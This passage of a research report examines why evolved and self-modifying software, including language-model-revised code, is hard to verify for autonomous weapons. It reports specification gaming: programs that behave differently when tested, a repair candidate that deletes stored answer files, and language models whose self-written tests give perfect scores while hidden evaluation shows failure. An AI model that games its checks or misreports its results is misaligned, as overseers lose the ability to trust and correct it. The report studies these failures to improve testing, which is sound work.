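Ernest and Cohen recognised that this training might not prepare ALPHA for human opponents. A pilot might do something strange, inefficient or even suicidal just to confuse it, and the training might not include anything similar. They therefore built an interface that let people in the company fly against ALPHA, and adjusted ALPHA after these trials.

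The main evidence of ALPHA's skill comes from Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and air-combat instructor. He easily beat the older controller, but in repeated attempts against the mature version of ALPHA he never scored a kill, and it shot him down every time. In the mission that Ernest and Cohen analyse, ALPHA had four aircraft against two, but its missiles had a shorter range and it had no radar plane to support it.

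This evidence is striking but thin. Ernest and Cohen call the results preliminary and do not give the number of fights. Lee co-wrote the paper and had worked with Psibernetix on the tactics, so he was not an independent tester. Thales, the French company that bought Psibernetix in 2019, later announced that ALPHA had consistently beaten the world's top pilots in simulated combat, but Lee is the only pilot named in the 2016 paper.

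ALPHA also changed its behaviour during a mission. For instance, it altered the range at which it fired if the enemy kept evading its missiles. It is unclear from the description whether this was a mild form of learning in use or a fixed rule that takes recent results as an input. The developers planned further online learning.

Ernest and Cohen argue that ALPHA's design makes verification easier. Engineers can translate its fuzzy rules into formal logic, and a program can then check a stated property for all possible starting conditions at once. They present such proofs as possible, not as already done. A check might establish that the rules never order a particular action in a particular situation, but it couldn't rule out that an unfamiliar pilot will find a trick that works against them, because nobody can list every possible trick in advance.

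In every published account of its fights, ALPHA fought in a simulator. By late 2019 Thales was redesigning Psibernetix's algorithms for pilot-training software, according to Aviation Today (2019). Other air-combat software has since flown real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes more than 100 test points in which an AI system for evading missiles directly controlled the X-62A, an experimental jet. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported another set of real flights, with agents that engineers had trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. No published account describes a comparable flight by any of the three evolved systems.

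### Programs that fight inside a simulated computer

Core War, a programming game from 1984, allows much larger experiments than a flight simulator does. Players write short programs called warriors, which share the 8,000 memory cells of a simulated computer. The computer executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. Its memory does not separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions or its own. The aim is to make the opponent crash.

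In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 mini write and mutate warriors. Their fitness function divides N points among N warriors over a battle, and at each step the survivors share that step's points equally. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. A warrior therefore gains by surviving and by eliminating its opponents early.

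Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate evolutionary search against each of 294 fixed opponents, all warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 283 of the 294, but the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of them. Most had specialized against the one opponent they had met during evolution.

In the main experiment, the opponents changed during each run. A run began with one human-written warrior. In each round, the search evolved a new champion against earlier champions and added it to their list, leaving the old ones unchanged. Kumar and colleagues did 96 such runs from different starting warriors and also varied how many past champions the new one had to face.

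A warrior's generality was the share of 317 human-written warriors that it could beat or tie one-on-one without having trained against them. Average generality rose over the rounds whether the search kept one past champion or many, and one evolved warrior reached 84.5%. There were also 77% fewer cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, when the search kept ten past champions instead of one.

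### Similar results from different code

Over the rounds, warriors from independent runs grew more alike in behaviour, while their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues represented a warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the human-written opponents, and its code by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The convergence in behaviour was weak. It appeared only in the statistics for many runs together, and the fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

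If a developer repeats a search against a long and varied list of opponents, the new program may have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as the previous one, which would make its performance easier to predict. But a reviewer who has studied one program's code will have learned little about the next program's code.

But "behaviour" here means results against known opponents, not the actions that led to them. Two warriors could have identical scores but win in different ways. For a weapon, this difference between results and actions is the difference between technical and operational predictability. Two evolved guidance programs might reach their targets equally often in trials while one flies over a town that the other avoids.

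Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a warrior's generality could be predicted without running any battles. A simple statistical model given only the embedding of the code explained about 46% of the variation in generality (R² = 0.461). They consider this notable because a small change in the code can completely change a battle. The model is still a poor substitute for testing, since its error is about 73% of the error from guessing the average for every warrior (√(1 − 0.461) ≈ 0.73). They also caution that the comments the language model wrote in its code may be false.

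A Core War program may rewrite itself during a battle, but the simulator can replay the battle exactly from the same programs and starting positions. Self-modification therefore does not by itself prevent testers from reproducing what happened. They lose that ability when they cannot recreate the opponent and the surroundings, which is usually the case after a real engagement.

### Fixed against evolving opponents

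*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a maritime game of capture the flag between teams of three. A language model rewrote the candidates, each a complete strategy of 500 to 1,700 lines of Python. The researchers had turned to evolution after their reinforcement-learning policies failed to beat handwritten ones.

Their system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the pool of opponents and gives extra weight to the opponent that the champion handles worst. It also confirms promising candidates in 20 games per opponent instead of three. Li and colleagues compared it with two existing systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which keep the same opponents throughout. All three started from the same four handwritten strategies and ran for 400 iterations. The final test used five opponents from training and five that had played no part in it. These are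 the average win rates over three runs with the better of two language models:

| System | Opponents during evolution | Win rate against familiar opponents | Win rate against unfamiliar opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | Growing pool | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Fixed | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | Fixed | 69% | 31% |

A tester who had only the familiar opponents would have chosen ShinkaEvolve's strategy, which won only about a third of its games against new opponents. The paper's most useful result for anyone who has to approve a weapon is that a fairly small set of new opponents revealed this weakness, which the training score could not.

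The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the evolving opponents caused the improvement, because FAMOU differed from the other systems in several ways and used more computing. Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test with the other language model, switching off only the growing pool. A combined score for wins and margins fell from 0.521 to 0.450. But they ran this test only once, and the complete system's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.108, so the drop of 0.071 could easily be chance.

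Removing the 20-game checks lowered the score more, to 0.385. In preliminary trials, rankings from three games had a correlation of only 0.11 with rankings from 20 to 40 games, so the short matches were almost useless for determining which strategy was better. Evolving the opponents helps little if the search cannot identify which strategies beat them.

The rankings were also not fully consistent. With the better language model, OpenEvolve's strategies scored lower than ShinkaEvolve's on the ten-opponent test but beat them in direct matches. A single ranking of combat programs can therefore mislead a buyer who cares about one particular enemy.

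Unlike the older military projects, this work was tested outside simulation. At a 2026 competition, FAMOU's evolved strategy came first in the round-robin on real hardware and third in the simulated one. This is evidence that evolved tactics can work on physical machines, at least in a game with a marked field, published rules and no bystanders.

The unfamiliar opponents were handwritten strategies, and some used the same ideas as the training opponents, such as auctions to assign roles. FAMOU's 62% win rate was therefore against new opponents of a familiar kind. An enemy who has studied how a weapon behaves, and can choose the conditions in which to fight it, has good reason to use a different kind of strategy.

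## How selection exploits flaws in its own test

In the capture-the-flag experiment, ShinkaEvolve's strategies did much worse against unfamiliar opponents, which suggests that the search had fitted them to its own test. That test worked as its designers intended, but other tests contain mistakes, such as a simulator with wrong physics or a rule that measures the wrong thing. A search will fit its candidates to those mistakes too.

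A candidate's score in a faulty test has three parts:

score = quality + flaw + luck

Selection acts only on a candidate's total score, which is the sum of quality, flaw and luck. Quality is how well the candidate does what the engineers want. Flaw is what it gains on every run because the test is wrong, and luck varies from trial to trial. Suppose candidate A has a quality of 70, while candidate B has a quality of 40 but gains 50 points from an error in the simulator. B scores 90 and becomes the parent. Its offspring inherit the behaviour that triggers the error, and any mutation that triggers it more strongly raises the score further. A person writing the same program might never come across the error, but an evolutionary search runs thousands of variants and keeps the ones that score higher because of it.

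### Gaps in the scoring rule

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the researchers running them. In several, the fitness function measured something slightly different from what the researchers wanted.

One contributor, Krcah, bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the height gained by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better, which would have looked like a breakthrough if he had not watched them. He saw a heavy head on a long pole that kicked off, toppled head first and swung its foot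 into the air, which the new rule counted as a jump.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, counts how many tests a repaired program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate in the population then received a perfect score, although they were still broken. A candidate that can alter the test equipment can therefore corrupt other candidates' scores as well as its own.

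The case that should worry weapon testers most is one in which programs evolved to get past a screening test. Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations, and he didn't want them to evolve faster copying. After each mutation he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He made the inputs random, as they were in the normal environment. Programs then evolved to use the faster method only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and copied quickly afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and removing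 any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

Ofria's test removed the programs that copied themselves quickly during the test, and the survivors included some that copied themselves quickly at other times. This did not require the programs to have any intent to deceive him. Something similar could happen to a weapon if its developers checked every generation for attacks on forbidden targets, always in the same simulated village, and bred from the candidates that passed. The check would favour programs that hold fire only in that village just as much as programs that spare forbidden targets everywhere.

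### Errors in the simulator

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the brake pressure on the drums. Programs scored well if they stopped the aircraft with little stress on the airframe, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

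The programs' high scores came from an overflow error. A computer that stores a number in a fixed space can return to zero when the number grows too large, as a car's odometer does. The evolved programs commanded a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which meant no stress. On a real carrier, the same commands could have torn the aircraft apart. Feldt caught the error because the results were suspiciously good so early, but a flaw that improved scores by only a few per cent might have gone unnoticed.

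An error can also be harmless until a search finds the designs that make it large. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that advanced time in steps, with longer steps for robots with fewer cells to save computation. The search produced robots of only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground during the long steps before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them out with an upward force, and the added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team had to change the time steps, the ground contact and the minimum size of a robot.

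A validated simulator may not be accurate for evolved weapons. An air force may have checked its simulator against years of flights by missiles that engineers designed, but those checks show only that it is accurate for missiles flown in familiar ways. An evolutionary search may move towards manoeuvres that no engineer has tried, where nobody has compared the simulator with reality.

Some surprises in the collection are not errors. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, expecting the arm only to push a small box around. The search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the fingers apart and lodged between them, which let the arm carry it. Developers who switch off a function to restrict an evolved weapon would need to check that the program can't achieve the same effect another way.

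### Accidents of the hardware

Running every candidate on real equipment avoids the need for a simulator, but the equipment has peculiarities of its own. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuitry is set by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Thompson let the search use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's cells and gave the circuit no clock for timing the input. Each of the 50 candidates in a generation ran on the chip and received ten half-second tones in random order. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible error.

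Thompson then held cells at constant values and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit did worse when he held them constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally design such chips so that these effects don't matter, but the search didn't rule out circuits that relied on them.

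The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made brief errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. He did not try a second chip in the 1996 paper, though he expected trouble there. In later tests, the circuit did worse on another chip of the same model. To measure how much such chips differ, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of a newer model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

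Thompson's circuit met its fitness function's criteria, but its trials were too narrow because they covered only one patch of silicon in one room. Evolved guidance software would be less exposed to this problem, since it would run on an ordinary processor, whose clock hides small differences between chips. But it could depend on the sensors and motors used in its trials. A steering program evolved on a prototype with an unusually quick fin motor might oversteer or understeer in production copies, all of which would carry the same program.

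### From simulator to world

Roboticists call the difference between a simulated environment and the real one the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference it makes to a particular program:

performance gap = |J_sim − J_real|

Here J is the total reward that the program can expect in each environment. The performance gap depends on how much the program relies on what the simulator gets wrong, so it can be small even in a crude simulator, or large in a good one that gets only a few things wrong. Simulators rarely model batteries, for instance, so a simulated drone may pull out of a dive with power that a real drone lacks when its battery voltage sags. Simulators also usually represent people as simple agents with preset movements, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a program may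 exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave. In a weapon, those assumptions would include how civilians move when they hear a drone.

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) argue in *The Transferability Approach* that the most efficient solutions in simulation often exploit phenomena that the simulator models badly. If so, the candidate with the highest simulated score can be one of the worst to install in a real machine.

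The oldest remedy is to add noise to the simulated sensors and motors, so that a program cannot rely on exact values. The evolved lander H, for example, touched down at zero speed from exactly 90 m, but would hit the ground at 4.5 m/s from 95 m. Random starting heights would have exposed this flaw during the search. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested the idea with a simulation built from measurements of a small two-wheeled robot. According to *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, studies of this kind confirmed the intuition that noise should match real conditions closely. Using noise this way therefore requires measuring those conditions first.

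A broader version, domain randomization, varies the simulated world. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, which then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Other teams have varied weight, friction and delays, but one group working with a four-legged robot also had to improve its model of the motors. *World Models* (2026) explains that randomization changes the numbers in a physics engine but not the engine's assumptions. If the engine treats every object as rigid, no choice of friction will make a wing bend. Similarly, Feldt's braking programs still worked when the aircraft's weight varied, because the overflow error was present every time.

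Two simulators written by different people are more likely to expose an error of that kind, since they are unlikely to share it. A braking force that one recorded as zero would appear enormous in the other. Roboticists have used two simulators to evolve a ball kick for the humanoid robot Nao, and the kick transferred reasonably well to the real machine. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) proposes another approach, a function that estimates how far the simulation can be trusted for each type of solution, so that the search can avoid behaviour the simulator models badly. Such estimates require at least occasional trials on the real robot.

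Real trials remain the most direct check, and they often show a drop in performance. He and Xu cite an experiment in which robot policies trained in reconstructions of real scenes succeeded in 86.25% of real attempts, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. The first group failed more than five times as often. These policies were trained, not evolved, and handled objects in a laboratory. The evidence that any remedy works is weaker than the number of papers suggests. He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer in robot learning and found only 15 that both isolated what had been transferred and reported how much results varied. They found no independent replication that met their definition.

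To remedy the problem in his own circuit, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A weapon's developers could likewise run trials on several production copies and in several climates. But they can't include the enemy in those trials, and every real trial is expensive if the munition destroys itself on impact.

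### Luck in the winner's record

Even with a perfect simulator, luck inflates the winner's average score, as described earlier. Luck also inflates results on pass-or-fail tests, and the inflated results can look like proof of safety.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate guidance programs, each of which fails in 5% of engagements, and each is tested in 100 independent trials. The chance that a given candidate passes every trial is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so about six of the 1,000 will do so. The chance that at least one candidate passes every trial is over 99%.

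The developers pick one of the six and truthfully report 100 passes in 100 trials. A statistician who doesn't know about the other candidates calculates which failure rates are compatible with this record. A program with failure rate p passes every trial with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which drops below 5% when p exceeds about 3%. The statistician concludes with 95% confidence that the program fails less than 3% of the time, but its true failure rate is 5%.

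The calculation would have been sound for a program chosen before the trials, but it fails here because the developers chose this one for its clean record. They could correct for this by allowing for all 1,000 candidates, which raises the bound from 3% to about 9.4%, making it valid but much less useful.

Fresh trials, which played no part in the selection, solve the problem without this loss. In another 100 trials, the chosen program would fail about five times on average, and its chance of a second clean record is again only 0.6%. But if the developers discard every program that fails and keep submitting new ones until one passes, the final test becomes part of the selection and its trials are no longer fresh.

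A clean record is still useful evidence when candidates differ in reliability. If ten of the 1,000 programs fail 0.1% of the time and the rest fail 5% of the time, about nine of the good programs and six of the poor ones will pass all 100 trials. A program picked at random from those 15 has about a 60% chance of being good, up from 1% before testing, but that is still too low to justify fielding it in a weapon.

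Running new trials removes the effect of luck on a program's score, but not the effect of a flaw in the test itself. Feldt's braking programs would have passed any number of new landings in the same simulator.

The same precautions apply to software that language models revise. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers may use related cases to build updates, choose between them and report final performance, so that adaptation to the test looks like general progress. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised a library of skills for checking work. Performance on tasks kept out of the revision process sometimes fell from one round to the next, which the paper describes as consistent with selection on development scores.

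### Software that writes its own tests

Self-modifying software may also write the tests that decide which changes it keeps. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied this with Atari video games. (This is not the team that evolved the lander program.) Seven language models each started with a weak game-playing program and a set of tests, and could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The researchers measured the resulting programs in an evaluation hidden from the models, with altered conditions such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous action.

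GPT-5.5's programs had a perfect self-score in every game:

| Game | Random play | Human reference | GPT-5.5's program, hidden evaluation | Its self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 1.00 |

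Across all seven models and five games, all 35 final self-scores were at least 0.70, and 27 were at least 0.90. But 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that lost every point, which is only slightly worse than random play, so the count makes the failures look somewhat more severe than they were. Some models never found a good program, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, the hidden score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout.

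Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a system may be unable to judge its own changes. If α is the probability that it rejects a harmless change and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one, then α + β ≥ 1 − d, where d measures how much the evidence available to the system differs between harmless and harmful changes, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete difference). If d is 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, so at least one is 0.45 or more. The system can lower this limit only by getting evidence that distinguishes the cases better, not by reasoning more carefully about the same evidence.

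Their remedy is a sealed audit, a fixed program outside the model's control that runs the old and new versions on hidden cases before each update and rejects the new one if it is clearly worse. The model learns only whether the audit accepted the change. In Breakout, all six models tested this way did better on average than without protection. Gemini 3 Flash's mean score, for example, rose from 7.9 to 30.0. When the researchers revealed the audit's scores to the models, five did worse and one did equally well, though with only three runs per condition, much of the difference could be due to chance.

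A smaller comparison, which gave each method the same number of attempted changes, makes the benefit of secrecy less clear. Four models averaged 7.7 without protection, 15.4 with the sealed audit, and 13.9 with a gate that used each model's own tests but kept the previous version after a rejection. Much of the gain may therefore have come from keeping the old version. The audit also once wrongly accepted a program that scored better on the hidden cases but worse in the final evaluation.

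These were small games, and the altered conditions account for some of the difference between self-scores and hidden scores. A weapon that updated itself in the field would also face altered conditions, and it could not easily carry hidden test cases that represented a new enemy.

### How often this happens

The story of the robot Gaak shows how little a single anecdote can establish. In the version Roff repeated, Gaak crossed a car park and reached the M1 motorway. *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002), a newspaper report published the day after the incident, mentions no motorway. Staff had moved Gaak from the arena to a makeshift paddock. Noel Sharkey, the professor in charge, said he turned his back and returned to find it had forced its way out. It had gone down a slope and through the front door, and a visitor nearly drove over it at the entrance to the car park.

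The account comes from Sharkey and the motorist. The Independent reported that the centre had built a 500-seat auditorium for a public show starring Gaak and the other robots, so a daring escape was good publicity. Sharkey said that the robots had learned a great deal since March, but Higgens does not describe any examination of Gaak's program or comparison with a robot that could not learn.

Lehman and colleagues offer much better evidence, because the researchers involved supplied the accounts and had often traced the cause. But they asked for surprising anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the searches in which nothing odd happened, so the collection shows that exploitation occurs in many kinds of system, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between the intended goal and the actual one is probably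 the most common way evolution surprises researchers, but they leave measuring such surprises to future work.

The missing cases could make exploitation look too common, because uneventful searches don't produce anecdotes. They could also make it look too rare, because researchers usually fix a faulty simulator and publish only the final runs, and any exploit that nobody noticed is also missing. A missile that gains 3% in range from a small error in simulated drag is harder to spot on a screen than a falling tower or a vibrating robot.

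In the Atari experiment, 15 of 35 programs with high self-scores (43%) did worse than random play. That rate measures how often self-written tests missed a failure under those conditions, not how often a search exploits a flaw in a fitness function that people wrote, so applying it to weapons would be a mistake. A weapon's developers could measure a more relevant rate by testing the best candidates from each of their own searches in a second simulator or on a test range, and counting how many lose most of their advantage there.

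## Software that changes itself after release

When a search exploits a flaw in its test, the resulting fault enters the program before release, so developers may still find it in new trials. Some programs also change after release. They adjust their parameters during use, retrain on data from the field, or rewrite their own code. These mechanisms differ in what triggers a change, how much of the program it can alter, and whether anything checks the new version before it takes effect.

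### Adjusting parameters

The simplest mechanism is a rule that measures the system's performance and adjusts a few numbers in response. For example, an autopilot might compare the turn the pilot asked for with the turn the aircraft made, and react more strongly if the aircraft lagged. The new values usually take effect at once, without an acceptance step, and influence the next measurement.

Unlike frozen software, a program that adjusts itself can drift even when the world stays the same, because its measurements depend partly on its own settings. Suppose a detector gives every object a score between 0 and 1 and accepts those above a threshold t as targets. The threshold starts at 0.90. The designers want it to follow the scores down if dust dims the lens, so after each batch of objects the detector applies this rule:

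new t = 0.9t + 0.1 × (mean accepted score − 0.1)

If the accepted scores always lie evenly between t and 1, their mean is (1 + t)/2, and the rule becomes:

new t = 0.9t + 0.1 × ((1 + t)/2 − 0.1) = 0.95t + 0.04

The first update lowers t from 0.90 to 0.895. The detector now accepts slightly weaker objects, which lowers the mean and therefore the threshold again. After n batches, t = 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.95ⁿ, so the threshold approaches 0.80.

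| Batches | Threshold t | Objects accepted, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.895 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.860 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 0.821 | 1.79 |
| 60 | 0.805 | 1.95 |

The detector ends up accepting almost twice as many objects, and the original version would have rejected the additional ones. A regression test that compared each version with the previous one and allowed up to 10% more acceptances would pass every update, but a comparison with the original version would fail at the third batch.

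An enemy who knew the rule could push the threshold below 0.80, where it would otherwise stop. If the enemy filled the scene with decoys that score just above t, the mean accepted score would be roughly t, and each batch would lower the threshold by about 0.01. After 30 batches it would be near 0.60, where the detector might accept farm vehicles. The enemy would have to keep adjusting the decoys as the threshold fell, which is difficult without access to a copy of the weapon. A fixed lower limit on t would limit both problems, but also how far the detector could adapt to a dusty lens.

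### The X-15 accident

The best-documented failure of software or electronics that adjusts itself in use happened on the X-15, a crewed research rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. The X-15 climbed out of the atmosphere and came back, so the same tail movement could have almost no effect at one moment and a violent one a minute later. Its control system multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rotation by a number called the gain, and moved the tail accordingly. The gain needed to be higher in thinner air.

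One of the three X-15s had an adaptive system, the MH-96, that set the gain itself. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the system monitored the aircraft for oscillation at the frequencies where instability was likely to begin. It raised the gain when it found none and lowered the gain when oscillation appeared. This kept the gain as high as the aircraft could tolerate without measuring air density.

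According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the gain often drifted above or below its ideal value, usually without the pilot noticing. The dangerous errors occurred when a large command saturated the electronics and masked the small oscillation that the system was designed to detect. The system then raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The report describes two flights when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch control was using all the available tail movement.

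On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft to 266,000 feet (about 81 km). On the way up, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft's heading drifted, and it entered a spin at about 70 km and five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin at about 36 km, upside down in a steep dive but with a good chance of recovering. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, and its gain did not fall as the air thickened. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, includes a timeline in which the tail surfaces swung to their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died.

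NASA's *Michael J. Adams* reports that the accident board concluded Adams had let the aircraft stray because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo. The electrical disturbance had degraded the controls and added to his workload, and the adaptive system then caused the aircraft to break up. Neither of the board's two main recommendations, a heading display for the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo, concerned the adaptive system.

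Barshi and colleagues, in their later analysis, attribute the accident less to the pilot. They identify the untested experiment as the accident's trigger, and find no evidence that disorientation impaired Adams during the climb or the planned manoeuvres. They also list the MH-96's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a known weakness. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the system off when he took manual control, but he was extremely busy and evidently forgot. An autonomous munition has no pilot to do this, so its designers would have to build in another way to disengage the adaptive part.

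One accident is weak evidence of how often adaptive control fails. The X-15 programme made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96 adaptive controller, so a fatal accident unrelated to the controller would still have had a 33% chance of happening on one of those 65. The evidence against the MH-96 is the recorded oscillation and the known mechanism. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

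Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft with one tail surface 80% less effective, and found that a modern adaptive controller completed the flight, while a model of the MH-96 lost control. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, because they assumed the size of the fault and could not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

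### NASA's F-15 trials

Four decades later, NASA tested a more ambitious system on a modified F-15 fighter. A small neural network added corrections to the ordinary flight controls. When the aircraft's response differed enough from the intended one, the network changed its weights, up to 80 times a second and within fixed limits.

In one set of flights, which Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, describes, engineers made the aircraft progressively less stable by changing how its canards, the small wings near the nose, moved. They then measured how much gain the pitch controls could lose before the aircraft became unstable. A larger figure means a greater safety margin. Bosworth reports these margins in decibels, and the table converts them to percentages:

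| Simulated damage | Tolerable loss of gain, no adaptation | Tolerable loss of gain, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest (−0.50) | 46% | 52% |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% |

Adaptation clearly helped, especially when the damage was severe. But when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the −1.50 setting, the network's weights kept changing instead of settling, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed commands more closely, but its margin against a different, high-frequency instability shrank. The learning rule reduced the error that the network could measure, but it did not measure the safety margin. Bosworth notes that the network would respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations had begun.

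The figures in the table therefore apply to only one set of weights. To calculate them, Bosworth held the weights at their average values during the manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Different manoeuvres would have produced different weights and margins. A tester who certified the aircraft on the basis of that table would be certifying a controller that the next hard turn might change.

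The second set of flights simulated a jammed tail surface, with mixed results. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, had two pilots fly in formation and rate the aircraft's handling from 1 (best) to 10. With adaptation, Pilot A's ratings hardly changed, but Pilot B rated pitch control for precise formation-keeping a point worse in two of the three cases and the same in the third. He also twice gave sideways control a 7 because the aircraft began to rock from side to side as he tried to correct it. The rocking produced errors too small for the network to detect, so it did not adjust the weight that could have stopped the rocking.

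The pilots adapted too. Pilot A rated precise formation-keeping a 5 on his first flight with the jammed surface, before any trial of the network, and gave it a better rating of 3 on a later date, again without the network. Testers who compare an adaptive system with a frozen one can therefore mistake the operator's learning for a benefit of the software. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues later summarized the benefit for jammed surfaces as little or none, and set out to improve the system.

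### Copies that grow apart

The two pilots flew the same software with the same simulated failures, but it learned different weights. The weight most responsible for the rocking was higher in all three of Pilot B's flights than in any of Pilot A's. Six flights are too few to say how much of this difference came from the pilots' habits, but they show how identical copies of a program can become different as they learn.

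The same would happen to a fleet of weapons that adjusted themselves separately. For example, two weapons could have detectors that use the threshold rule above. One works where accepted scores always spread evenly between t and 1, and its threshold falls towards 0.80. The other encounters mostly unmistakable targets, with a mean accepted score that stays at 0.99, so its threshold settles at 0.89. An object that scores 0.85 is then a target for the first weapon but not for the second, although both left the factory with identical software and test results. If 100 such weapons each updated once a day for a month, they could produce 3,000 versions to test.

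Developers can keep the copies alike by pooling what each one learns and sending them all the same update, as Scaleout and AI Verse plan to do with federated learning. But pooling also spreads mistakes, so a single corrupted weapon can affect every other. For a swarm, this is arguably worse than having weapons that fail in different ways.

### Retraining on field data

Retraining can change every parameter in a model, often millions of them. A schedule, a new batch of recordings or a drop in accuracy may trigger it. People or an automatic process then compare the new model with the old one on a set of test cases, and install the new one if it does at least as well. This comparison is an acceptance step, which the X-15 and F-15 systems lacked, but its value depends on the test cases.

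A model can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones because the same parameters serve both, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a vehicle recogniser is right 95% of the time in both desert and snow. Retraining it on a season's recordings, 90% of them from the desert, raises its accuracy there to 98% but lowers it in snow to 80%. On test cases drawn from the same season, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80 = 96.2%, so the new model passes even though its error rate in snow has quadrupled. Separate tests for each kind of terrain would reveal the loss, but only for terrain included in the tests.

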